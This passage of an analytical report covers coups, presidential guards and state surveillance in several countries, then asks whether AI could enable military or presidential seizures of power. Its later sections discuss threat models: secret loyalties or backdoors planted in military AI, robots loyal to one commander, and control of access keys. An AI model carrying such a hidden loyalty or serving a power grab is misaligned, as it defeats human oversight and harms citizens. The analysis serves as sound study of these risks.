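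Another Chinese company, CEIEC, offered a system to track people through their phones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* describes it as a proposal, so it counts as an announced system, not one known to be in use.

### Thailand

Thailand's army has staged about a dozen successful coups since 1932. In September 2006 it removed Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra while he was in New York. The generals restored civilian rule after about fifteen months, and Thaksin's allies won the next election. In May 2014, after months of street protests against a government led by Thaksin's sister, the army chief, General Prayuth Chan-ocha, invited the rival politicians to peace talks at an army club. When they failed to agree on the second day, he had them arrested there and took power.

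Prayuth's junta was more careful than its predecessor to keep control after an election. Its 2017 constitution let the junta choose 250 senators, who for the next five years voted for prime minister alongside the 500 elected members of the lower house. A candidate needed 376 of the 750 votes. If the senators voted together, the army's candidate needed only 126 elected members (about 25%), while an opponent needed 376 (about 75%).

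The rule kept Prayuth in office in 2019 and stopped the leader of the reformist Move Forward party from becoming prime minister in 2023. Move Forward had won the most seats and assembled a coalition of 312 members, but only 13 senators supported its leader. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party in 2024.

The senators' power to choose the prime minister has expired. Their successors still approve appointments to the Constitutional Court and the election commission, and a third of them must agree to any amendment of the constitution. A law drafted under the earlier junta of 2006 also protects the army. It gives a committee dominated by senior officers control over generals' promotions, so a civilian defence minister can't simply appoint friendly commanders. The army owns a lot of land and has radio and television interests, though its businesses are much smaller than the Egyptian military's.

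Civilians govern Thailand in late 2026. Anutin Charnvirakul became prime minister in September 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed Thaksin's daughter over a leaked phone call in which she criticised a Thai general. His conservative party came first in the February 2026 election. Fighting with Cambodia in 2025 had made the army more popular, which probably helped him and made it harder to win support for reducing the army's powers.

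Thailand's documented cyber operations have mostly relied on human operators. In October 2020 Twitter removed 926 accounts that it linked to the Royal Thai Army. Researchers at Stanford found that the accounts praised the army and attacked its critics but attracted very little attention. Citizen Lab and two partners reported in 2022 that someone had infected the phones of at least 30 activists and their supporters with Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. They suspected a Thai government operator but couldn't identify the agency. Neither operation needed AI. A language model could write livelier posts than the army's staff did, but livelier posts wouldn't by themselves attract an audience.

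AI appears mainly in Thailand's far south, where the army has fought Malay Muslim separatists since 2004. From 2019, the authorities there required people to have their faces scanned to register a SIM card, and cut off service to those who didn't comply. The army-led security command also said it would use AI to analyse footage from about 8,200 cameras. Rights groups documented the phone registration well because thousands of people went through it, but there is much less evidence that the camera analysis works.

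### How the four compare

| Country | Who governs in late 2026 | AI in use | Ordinary surveillance | Planned or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | A former army commander | Video analysis in the new capital | Internet monitoring, spyware | Political use of the capital's cameras |
| Pakistan | Civilians, with a dominant army chief | Police face recognition | Phone interception, national firewall | AI analysis of the ISI's intercepts |
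| Myanmar | A former army commander | Face-recognition cameras in the capital | Phone interception, national firewall | Location tracking from CEIEC |
| Thailand | Civilians, with a largely self-governing army | Face scans for phone cards in the south | Spyware, fake accounts | AI analysis of southern cameras |

The two armies whose former commanders are presidents don't have noticeably better AI than the other two. In all four countries, the police or civilian ministries run many of the systems, so a general who wants to use those systems needs either their cooperation or his own access. Most of the evidence comes from leaks, sales records and infected phones, which show what a state bought more often than how the state used it.

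None of the takeovers relied on AI. Sisi had the support of the army and of crowds in the streets. Prayuth arrested his opponents in a meeting room. Min Aung Hlaing had face-recognition cameras in the capital when he launched his coup, but he already knew where the politicians were staying, and his soldiers switched off the networks that surveillance depends on. Myanmar's interception equipment may have helped the army prepare, though no one has shown how.

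How much surveillance helps these armies keep power is harder to judge. The best example of AI helping is the arrests in Pakistan after May 2023. Yet in the election nine months later, candidates backed by the imprisoned Khan won more seats than any party, even though the authorities had taken away their shared election symbol. Khan's party also used AI, cloning his voice to deliver speeches he wrote in prison. His opponents still formed the government. Thai voters also chose the reformists in 2023 despite the army's online campaigns, but the Senate kept them out of government. In both countries, the army's allies controlled what happened after the vote, and this mattered more than knowing what people thought.

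### Foreign suppliers

All four armies depend on foreign companies for their most advanced surveillance, and a few suppliers have served more than one of these countries. Sandvine equipped networks in Egypt and Pakistan, and Geedge supplies Pakistan and Myanmar. Amnesty International's *Shadows of control* reports that executives behind Nexa, which had sold Cerebro to Egypt, bought Datafusion, which sells to Pakistan. A few export decisions can therefore affect several military governments at once.

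This gives exporting countries some leverage. In February 2024 the United States restricted trade with Sandvine because of how Egypt used its products. The company promised to leave Egypt and dozens of other countries, and Washington lifted the restrictions that October. But Pakistan had already replaced Sandvine with Geedge. Export controls can delay surveillance or make it more expensive, but they don't stop a government that can buy from China instead. Even the Chinese firewall in Pakistan used hardware and software from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France, so Western governments could still make it harder to operate.

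Dependence on suppliers also creates risks for the armies. A team of Chinese technicians installed Myanmar's firewall, and technicians who set up such a system can learn a good deal about whom it monitors. An army that acted against its supplier's interests might also lose access to updates and spare parts. Downloadable language models avoid this problem, but armies still need suppliers for cameras, interception equipment and computers.

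### Resistance in Myanmar

Myanmar is the best test of whether technology can keep a junta in power, because millions of people there refused to accept military rule. After soldiers shot protesters in 2021, many young people joined new militias or the ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. The junta controlled the phone networks and had cameras in the cities, but neither was much use in the hills. Fighters could use Starlink satellite terminals to get round internet shutdowns.

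They also took the lead in drones. Volunteers adapted commercial and agricultural models to drop small bombs, and in October 2023 three ethnic armies used large numbers of them in an offensive that captured towns and army posts near the Chinese border. In August 2024 the army lost a regional headquarters for the first time, at Lashio. A BBC study that December estimated that the military fully controlled only 21% of the country, although it held most of the big cities.

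The army then copied its opponents' use of drones. It bought drones and jamming equipment from China and Russia, created specialised drone units, and won back several towns in 2025. People flew most of these drones by remote control, and there is little evidence that either side has relied on weapons that choose their own targets. The army's recovery was also helped by its aircraft, which the resistance lacked, and by the conscription of young men, which began in 2024. China helped too, by closing border crossings and pressing the ethnic army that held Lashio until it handed the city back in April 2025.

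The technology used by Myanmar's junta did not prevent a large armed rebellion or the junta's worst defeats. It may have helped the army hold the cities, where informers, checkpoints and cameras work together and a resistance cell is easier to find. By July 2026 Min Aung Hlaing was still promising to enforce conscription while fighting continued across much of the country.

Conscription suggests that what Myanmar's army lacked most was soldiers. Cameras can help catch men who avoid the draft, but they can't make those men fight well, and many soldiers have deserted or surrendered. Robots that could replace infantry would solve that problem. The junta would almost certainly have to buy them abroad, most likely from China, which showed at Lashio that it can limit either side's gains.

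## Are guards, police and paramilitaries likelier than the army to keep or take power?

Rulers who fear their generals often keep a second armed force that doesn't answer to the army. Presidential guards, militarised police and paramilitaries usually defend the ruler who pays them, and regular soldiers have led far more coups than these forces have. But guards sometimes take power themselves. Guard commanders led both successful coups of 2023, in Niger and Gabon.

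### The guardianship dilemma

The usual view of the guardianship dilemma is that a dangerous enemy makes coups more likely, because the ruler has to build up an army that could then stage one.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this leaves out what happens after the coup, when the general still has to defeat the enemy, now as ruler. Malian soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, and the rebels captured the main northern towns within weeks.

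In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how much to spend on his forces. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever wins has to face an outside threat. Let S be the general's strength, meaning his competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the threat has a strength of T. Then:

- chance that a coup succeeds: S / (S + 1)
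- chance that the general defeats the threat: S / (S + T)

A loyal general who survives the threat receives b, his share of the benefits under the present ruler. A general who seizes power and survives receives 1. Losing to either opponent leaves him with nothing, and attempting a coup costs him c whatever happens. His choices are therefore worth:

- loyalty: b × S / (S + T)
- a coup: S / (S + 1) × S / (S + T) − c

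McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25, c = 0.30, a small threat of 1 and a large threat of 4. If the general's strength is 4, a coup has an 80% chance of success.

| Threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Large (4) | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general rebels when the threat is small but stays loyal when it is large, even though his army is equally strong in both cases. He gains little from a coup if he then has only an even chance of surviving the enemy.

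A ruler who knows that the threat is small can prevent a coup by cutting the general's strength to about 2.2. But when the general knows more about the threat than she does, she can misjudge how strong to make him. If she arms him for a large threat and it turns out to be small, he overthrows her. If she keeps him weak and the threat turns out to be large, his chance of defeating it falls from 50% to about 35%. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, not the threats themselves, causes coups.

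The evidence that outside threats make coups less likely is mixed. Some studies found fewer coups during wars and international crises. But *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) reports that coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, and that nearly a quarter of attempts since 1950 took place during one. This is evidence against the model, which treats rebels like any other outside threat. One possible explanation is that officers blame the ruler for losing. They often think that removing the ruler would improve the chance of victory, but in the model it never does, because the same general fights the enemy either way.

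The model also assumes that the ruler's own guards are loyal, but their commander has the same choice as the general.

### Do rival forces prevent coups?

Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing in which rulers create armed forces outside the army's command. To test whether it works, the political scientist Erica De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to record who supervised, staffed and equipped the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Many earlier researchers had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so they couldn't tell whether the rival forces had kept those rulers in power.

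De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival forces. To find out why, she examined sixteen attempts, twelve of which had failed. Rival forces could make a coup harder to coordinate, since guards and soldiers answer to different people and rarely meet. But she found more evidence that some guards fight because they expect a new junta to disband or demote them. Their resistance matters because a coup is a coordination game, and a plotter can't credibly claim that everyone has joined him while some guards are still fighting.

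Creating a force to counterbalance the army is the risky step. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* summarizes De Bruin's 2020 book, which found that coup attempts are more likely in the year after a ruler creates such a force. Soldiers may resent losing money and status to it. Rulers may also create these forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule this out.

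The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the type of new force. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police made no statistically significant difference. Individual cases don't always follow these averages. In Ghana, the army and police overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he had built up a presidential guard.

A guard that helps defeat coups may not make a ruler safer if creating it also provokes more attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new guard raises the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 4% to 6% and cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50% to 35%. The ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup then rises slightly, from 2% to 2.1%.

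Powell (2014), however, in *Trading coups for civil war*, points to evidence that coup-proofing makes coup attempts rarer as well as less successful. He measures coup-proofing more broadly than De Bruin does, and an old, accepted guard may deter plotters where a new one provokes them. Both scholars see a risk of civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but are more likely to if the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the one in 1965, which became a civil war.

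Her research concerns ordinary military coups in countries where the norms against them are weaker than in the United States. It doesn't show what a guard would do if its own ruler attempted a self-coup.

### Generals or crowds

Dictators also have to fear the public, and organizing the security services to prevent a coup makes them worse at preventing an uprising. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, calls this the coercive dilemma. To prevent a coup, a dictator divides the security services into competing agencies and recruits from a narrow group he trusts. But he needs a single agency to prevent an uprising, with people from every part of society who will hear about discontent early.

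The choice between a divided security force and a unified one affects how many people die. A divided force drawn from one sect or region knows little about everyone else, so it can't identify a protest's organisers before it starts. Its members also have material and social reasons to escalate violence. A unified, broadly recruited force can rely more on surveillance and a few targeted arrests.

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had eight overlapping security forces and no agency to coordinate them. It had about one internal security officer for every 5,090 people, compared with one for every 132 in Taiwan under its dictatorship. In a country of 40 million, those ratios would mean roughly 7,900 and 303,000 officers. A dictator could not fill 303,000 posts with relatives and old comrades, so extensive surveillance used to require recruiting outsiders.

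### Niger

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard, which was much smaller than the army but already inside the palace, shut President Mohamed Bazoum in his residence. The guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had reportedly learned that Bazoum was about to replace him. The next day the army's leaders said they would go along with the guard to avoid bloodshed, and Tchiani became head of state.

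Tchiani justified the coup by saying that Bazoum was losing the war against jihadist groups. The war has since worsened, with casualties approaching 2,000 in 2025 and attacks reaching the capital, Niamey, in January and June 2026. allAfrica reports that Tchiani made himself transitional president until at least 2030, dissolved the political parties and promoted officers with personal ties to him. In 2025 soldiers at a desert garrison mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

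The men who attacked the junta in August 2026 included soldiers from the worst fronts. They took comrades hostage at the air base in Niamey and held out there for hours. According to ABC News, they outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them. The balance shifted when Russia's Africa Corps, a state-run force with only 200 to 300 people in Niger, joined the fight against them with troops and aircraft.

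Niger's presidential guard overthrew one ruler and later saved the next, its former commander Tchiani. It needed foreign help the second time because the other soldiers didn't stand aside. A foreign force is attractive as a guard because it has no obvious way to govern Niger itself, but Tchiani now owes his position partly to Moscow.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's dictator, Omar al-Bashir, set up the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013 from militias that had fought for him in Darfur. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, protected Bashir from his own army as well as from rebels. In April 2019, after months of protests, the RSF joined the army in overthrowing Bashir. *Surviving revolution and democratisation* describes how the army, the intelligence service and the RSF acted together again in October 2021, when they arrested the civilian prime minister.

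The army and the RSF fell out over merging the RSF into the army, which agreements on the transition to civilian rule required. The research institute GIGA puts this issue at the core of their struggle. The army wanted to complete the merger in two years and Hemedti wanted ten. On 15 April 2023 the two forces began fighting in Khartoum. Matthews, in *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, describes that day's fighting as a failed coup by the RSF that turned into a civil war, though each side accuses the other of starting the fighting.

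The RSF could keep fighting because it had tens of thousands of men, its own gold business and, according to United Nations experts and many others, weapons from the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them. In 2025 it announced a rival government, used long-range drones against the army's temporary capital and captured El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur. By then the RSF, once Bashir's counterweight to the army, had been trying to take over the state for years. It is the clearest example of the civil war risk De Bruin warns about.

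### Wagner's mutiny

Wagner was a private Russian army that fought for Vladimir Putin in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. It let him use force without relying entirely on his generals. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended the independence of their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin.

On 24 June Prigozhin's men took over the southern city of Rostov-on-Don without firing a shot, as Common Dreams recounts, and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several military aircraft on the way but met little resistance on the ground. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, thinks Prigozhin expected senior officers to support him and may not have been completely wrong. No senior officer did so openly. Within a day he accepted a deal brokered by Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, and two months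 later he died in a plane crash.

It is unclear whether this was a coup attempt. The think tank CEPA calls it a mutiny by Prigozhin, who wanted better terms and never meant to topple the regime. If so, he was attempting blackmail in Finer's sense. But War on the Rocks notes that Wagner promised Russia would soon have a new president.

Putin had another guard, the National Guard, which he created in 2016 and put under his former bodyguard, but it did not stop the column either. A counterweight protects a ruler only if its members are willing to fight, and many Russians in uniform waited that day to see what would happen. Putin responded by letting the National Guard have heavy weapons, which strengthened another force that could also threaten him.

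### Iran's Revolutionary Guards

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps has gained more power than any of these forces without staging a coup. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini founded it after the 1979 revolution to protect the new system from enemies at home and abroad, with a mandate separate from the regular army's. It has since acquired its own navy, missiles, intelligence service and business empire, and it runs the Basij, a volunteer force with members in streets and offices across the country.

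The Guards have threatened civilian leaders before. In a 1999 letter, 24 of their officers warned President Mohammad Khatami that they would intervene if he didn't crush student protests.

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. By law, the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chooses his successor. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) cites reports that four senior figures from the Guards pressured Assembly members to choose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, in some cases by threatening them and their families. In August, Mojtaba confirmed one of the four, Ahmad Vahidi, as the Guards' commander and put another, Hossein Taeb, in charge of the Basij. Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Guards in the 1980s, now runs the Supreme National Security Council.

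CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 5 December 2026 that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were "calling the shots" and could remove the supreme leader if they disliked what he did. Rudaw's *CIA chief says IRGC calls the shots in Iran* (2026) points out that the constitution gives them no such power. Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power by promoting hardliners close to him.

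Ratcliffe's country is at war with Iran, and Khamenei has not appeared in public since the war began, so outsiders have little evidence. The two accounts are also hard to tell apart because the men he promoted are Guards officers as well as his longtime allies. It would be a better test if he tried to dismiss Vahidi against the Guards' wishes.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards have helped decide who rules, which makes them praetorian. But they have little reason to replace the supreme leader with a general, because they protect him in exchange for religious legitimacy, which an armed force can't easily give itself.

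### What police and security forces do with AI

Security forces in democracies and dictatorships use some of the same AI tools. London's Metropolitan Police has used cameras in busy streets to compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces, led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, which is worrying, although the sample is very small.

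404 Media reported in June 2025 that US immigration officers could identify people by pointing a phone at them, using an app called Mobile Fortify. That month the border agency also flew large Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles, but people flew the drones and decided what to do with the pictures.

Iran uses similar technology to control how women dress. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a car carrying a woman without a headscarf. The app alerts the police and can text the owner a warning that officers may impound the car. The investigators also described drone surveillance of public places in Tehran and face-recognition software at a university gate.

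These tools did not prevent the nationwide protests that began in December 2025, and the Basij used guns to help crush them in January. *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026) puts the death toll in the thousands, while the Institute for the Study of War puts it in the tens of thousands. When Khamenei appointed Taeb to lead the Basij, he told him to build a "popular intelligence network" and use new technologies, so the regime apparently wants more informers as well as more technology.

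Prediction is the weakest of these uses. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used software to predict where crime would happen or who would commit it. But in 2023 The Markup, a news site, found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions one American system made for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Uprisings and coups are much rarer than burglaries, so software has even less data to learn from.

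Ordinary police forces are badly placed to seize a country. Britain has more than forty, and the United States has about 18,000 police agencies, most of them local. A national force that answers to the head of government is more useful to a leader attempting a self-coup. The Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had more than doubled its officers and agents, from 10,000 to 22,000. The expansion was for deportations, and there is no evidence that it was meant to counterbalance the army.

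### Smaller guards and stronger commanders

AI could ease the dilemma Greitens describes. Because surveillance with AI requires fewer people, a dictator could keep his security force exclusive and still watch the public. Armed drones could likewise reduce the number of fighters he needs. In Niger, a few hundred well-equipped Russians have already made a large difference, though they relied on aircraft and training, not AI.

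Suppose a ruler has 2,000 suitable recruits from families he trusts, but his guard needs 10,000 people. He has to find the other 8,000 elsewhere, and some of them may refuse to fire on people like themselves. If machines mean the guard needs only 2,000 people, he can do without outsiders.

This protects the ruler from everyone except the guard's commander, who now has fewer people to win over and stronger forces to use. McMahon and Slantchev's formulas illustrate this for a well-rewarded commander (b = 0.4), with a coup cost of 0.3 and a strength of 1 for both the outside threat and the ruler's other defences.

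| Situation | Chance a coup succeeds | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with a strength of 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Guard with a strength of 4 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Guard of 4, other defences doubled to 2 | 67% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The commander has no reason to rebel when his guard is weaker. Making the guard four times stronger gives him a reason to attempt a coup, even though his privileges are the same. The ruler can restore his loyalty by doubling the rival forces, but this also strengthens their commander, and De Bruin's findings suggest that creating new rival forces can provoke a coup attempt.

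In the model, coups happen because the general understands the threat better than the ruler does. An AI system that made the ruler less dependent on other people's briefings could therefore help the ruler avoid arming the general too heavily.

A ruler could instead have the machines obey him alone, the singular loyalty that Forethought warns about. The commander would then matter less, and the ruler would face the same dilemma with whoever maintains the software and holds the keys.

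A small guard would still have too few people to hold a whole country, so for some time yet, a guard that takes power will need the army's consent.

### What turns a protector into a contender?

Guards and paramilitaries mainly protect an incumbent, and police forces rarely try to rule. These forces are most dangerous when someone threatens to take them away from their commander. Tchiani reportedly faced dismissal, Hemedti faced a merger with the army, and Prigozhin was about to lose his men to the defence ministry. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the presidential guard seized power two days after a commission recommended disbanding it.

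Counterbalancing works because guards expect a junta to disband them, so they fight plotters. If the ruler threatens to disband them instead, the same motive gives them a reason to oppose the ruler.

Whether guards, police and paramilitaries can take or keep power depends partly on their money and weapons, and partly on how the army responds. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces had their own income and could fight for years. Wagner relied heavily on the Russian state, so its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, needed a quick deal. Niger's generals accepted the presidential guard's coup, but Burkina Faso's army marched on the capital and the guard there surrendered within about a week. When Ecuador's police rebelled over their pay in 2010 and trapped President Rafael Correa in a hospital, soldiers fought their way in and rescued him.

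Iran's experience suggests that a force can also gain power when the ruler dies or becomes too weak to control it. The supreme leader's death gave the Revolutionary Guards a chance to influence who succeeded him, so they didn't need to turn against him.

A slow merger with the army, such as the one planned in Sudan, gives a commander years to prepare. With an automated guard, a ruler could dismiss the commander and cancel his access to the machines within the same hour. But a commander who knows this has good reason to obtain his own access keys early, or to strike first.

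## Is an independent military seizure of power with AI unlikely?

In the countries that lead in AI, officers are unlikely to seize power on their own initiative, at least while their armies consist mostly of people. A seizure is more likely in coup-prone states, where soldiers have taken power about twice a year since 2020 and future plotters will have AI to help them. Six arguments support the view that a seizure is unlikely in the leading states, and most of the replies to them assume that armies will replace soldiers with machines.

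### Who the suspects are

Forethought doesn't give an overall ranking of the people it is most concerned about (AI company leaders, heads of state and military officials) or a probability for any of them, though it considers company leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties. *The coup that arrived early*, an essay about Forethought's report, points out that all these people could demand exclusive access to powerful AI without arousing obvious suspicion. A general, for instance, could cite national security.

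Other writers give officers a smaller role. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists who might take over an army's AI systems: foreign enemies, people at the companies that build them and people already in political power. The list doesn't include serving officers. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, does include "parts of the government or military" among those who might use secret loyalties. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise counts part of the American national security establishment among the few groups that might control a superintelligent AI and use it for a coup.

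Access to AI systems may matter more than military rank. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal use of AI, sorts possible plotters into people with privileged access, people with rogue access and the AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides every political and military authority. An engineer who had planted a backdoor in such a system could carry out a coup that a four-star general without access could not.

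In the best-known estimate, Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would require a couple of steps that are each less likely than not, such as a company leader deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. Two steps with a 40% chance each give 16%, which he treated as in the same rough range. He wondered if the figure should be higher, because either a company or the president could carry out a coup.

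Davidson gave no separate figure for generals. When his interviewer imagined an admiral making his robots loyal to himself, Davidson thought the people who buy the robots and set up their software would be better placed to do it. Serving commanders therefore probably account for only a small part of Davidson's 10%.

Surveys haven't filled the gap. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describes a survey whose stated aims are to learn what policymakers, military planners and technical experts think about timelines, thresholds and the probability of losing control of AI. Losing control of AI is a different danger from officers misusing it.

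### The record of the leading states

One reason for scepticism is that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. None of the roughly twenty long-standing rich democracies has had a successful military coup since 1950, and neither has China. Davidson also considers mature democracies robust against military coups. He worries more about elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power, as in Hungary and Venezuela.

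A long period without a coup in one country is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Chile had been a democracy for 46 years when its army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). By the 3/n rule of thumb, 46 years without a coup are compatible with a risk of up to 6.5% a year. The American record since 1789 lowers that upper limit to about 1.3%. It falls to 0.2% only if we pool the records of twenty countries and assume that the countries are alike.

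Rich democracies have had few coups, but Forethought argues that this record rests on soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions, so it may not apply to machines. Parties, courts and elections also protect these countries, though, and automating the army would leave those in place. Nobody knows how automation would change the risk, but a tenfold increase, from 0.2% to 2% a year, would give a rich democracy the same risk as the average country has had since 1950, or about 18% per decade.

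The record is good evidence about the next few years, when people will still do nearly all of an army's work, but poor evidence about an army of robots.

### Companies hold the models

Private companies train the strongest models and own much of the computing power that runs them. They also use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought expects this delay to matter much more once AI speeds up AI research, so an army that buys released models could fall far behind its suppliers.

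Governments can get around this by compelling companies to cooperate or by running models on their own networks, as the American military does. A government might also merge the leading companies' work into one national project to keep it from foreign rivals. That could give exclusive access to a handful of officials, possibly including generals. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Plotters could also go to the companies directly. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a May 2026 post, argues that they would plausibly try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever company controls the best model.

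But generals can't use all of a government's powers on their own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threats against Anthropic relied on the legal powers of the president and his appointees, and a general would need their help to use those powers. Even in Forethought's scenario about a national project, the project's director, Dr. Nathan Reeves, takes over while military leaders watch helplessly. Company ownership makes it much harder for officers to build up a secret lead over everyone else, though it would do little to stop them from using models they already have for a coup that lasts one night.

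### Rival services

An American general trying to seize power would have to contend with the other services and commands, each with its own troops, aircraft and networks. Davidson adds that a real automated military would use hundreds of AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that contractors would review many of the designs. Taking control of all this might be too difficult. He also suggests having one company's AI run a robot and giving another company's AI the ability to shut it down.

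Rival services sometimes cooperate, however. Argentina's navy rebelled in April 1963 and the army defeated it, but in 1976 the army, navy and air force took power together and divided the government's posts equally. Rivalry could also matter less in future. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may bring more of the drones under one officer, and if one supplier's AI designed most of the machines, a single flaw could give plotters access to all of them.

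Rivalry therefore protects strongly against one ambitious commander, but less so against the whole high command. It also depends on purchasing and organisational decisions that governments are making now, often for reasons unrelated to coups.

### Professional norms and short postings

American officers learn to stay out of politics, and their recent behaviour mostly fits that training. Rosa Brooks recalls that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly apologised in 2020 for appearing in combat uniform beside President Donald Trump after the authorities had cleared protesters. In January 2021 all the Joint Chiefs signed a memorandum that called the attack on the Capitol an assault on the constitutional process and confirmed that Joe Biden would become president. The memorandum contradicted their commander-in-chief, but they signed it to uphold the Constitution.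 Brooks finds that senior officers have kept their objections within constitutional norms and lost about as many arguments with civilians as they have won.

Officers also commonly change jobs every two or three years. Suppose a plot needs five commanders, and each has a one-in-three chance of moving in any given year. The chance that all five are still in place after a year is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

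Norms can erode, though. Brooks reports that Trump and his defense secretary have given partisan speeches at military bases and made clear that promotion depends on political loyalty. She also cites research suggesting that younger personnel are more partisan than older ones, and that the military increasingly sees itself as morally superior to civilian society. The public might not object as strongly as officers expect. In 2024, 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, far more than in Congress, the presidency or the courts, although they may trust the military because it doesn't govern.

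Purges have a mixed effect on the risk of an independent coup. Officers chosen for their loyalty to a president are less likely to overthrow him and more likely to help him stay in office unlawfully. They may still act independently later by refusing to accept his successor.

Automation would weaken the protection that short postings give. If AI reduced the number of commanders a plot needed from five to two, the chance that both were still in place after a year would be 44%. A machine secretly loyal to an officer would also remain loyal after he moved to another job. One partial remedy is Forethought's tentative proposal to forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising at home, where their norms matter most.

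### A president has an easier route

An officer planning a coup has to hide it, whereas a president can do much of the work openly. Davidson draws a similar contrast between AI companies and presidents. A company that plants a secret loyalty in its AI has to fear that someone will discover it with a better test five years later. A president can claim a legitimate reason for each step, and under current American law it might even be legal to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief. An officer who wants robots to obey him personally faces much the same risk of discovery as the company.

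A president seizing power may not need the army at first. Rosa Brooks describes how the small team at the Department of Government Efficiency, led by Elon Musk, used Trump's authority in early 2025 to take control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. A general could not have obtained that access just by asking for it. Within weeks the team had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending. Resistance inside the government largely collapsed "without a shot fired".

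However, a leader who breaks the law may eventually need soldiers, who can ask for something in return. In June 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry of Uruguay dissolved parliament with the army's support. The generals' influence grew, and in 1976 they removed him. The army stayed in power until 1985. Bordaberry's self-coup had led to military rule without the army having to overthrow a democracy by itself.

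Bargaining with a president may be the most plausible way for a military in a rich democracy to end up in power. The risk is probably greatest while an army is only partly automated, because the president would still need officers' cooperation, and one officer in charge of many machines could demand a lot in return. If all the machines obeyed the president, he would no longer need to bargain with officers.

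### Armies get what they want anyway

Most armies don't need to govern. Generals in Pakistan and Thailand have kept their privileges under civilian prime ministers, who take the blame when the economy does badly. A coup would put those privileges at risk.

But threats to an army's interests have often led to coups. Nordlinger thought defending those interests was the most common motive. In 1963 veterans of the French colonial army killed Togo's president, Sylvanus Olympio, after he refused to take them into his small national army. Colonel Ignatius Acheampong, who overthrew Ghana's elected government in 1972, complained that it had taken away the few amenities soldiers enjoyed. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf while the general was flying home, and the army took over within hours.

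Not every army turns against its government when its budget is threatened. According to Rosa Brooks, American military spending fell from 4.5% of GDP in 2009 to 2.7% in 2024, and the generals made no threats.

AI could be a larger threat because it might replace the soldiers themselves, and few things would antagonise officers more than a plan to abolish most of their jobs. The period just before automation could therefore be dangerous, since soldiers would still have their weapons and would know they were about to lose their influence.

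AI could also make power more valuable. Forethought thinks that whoever controls the leading AI country might come to dominate the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely. Let V be what officers have now, B the value of winning and C the value of failing. A coup is worthwhile for them if its chance of success is greater than (V − C) / (B − C). With invented values and C at −10, the threshold changes as follows:

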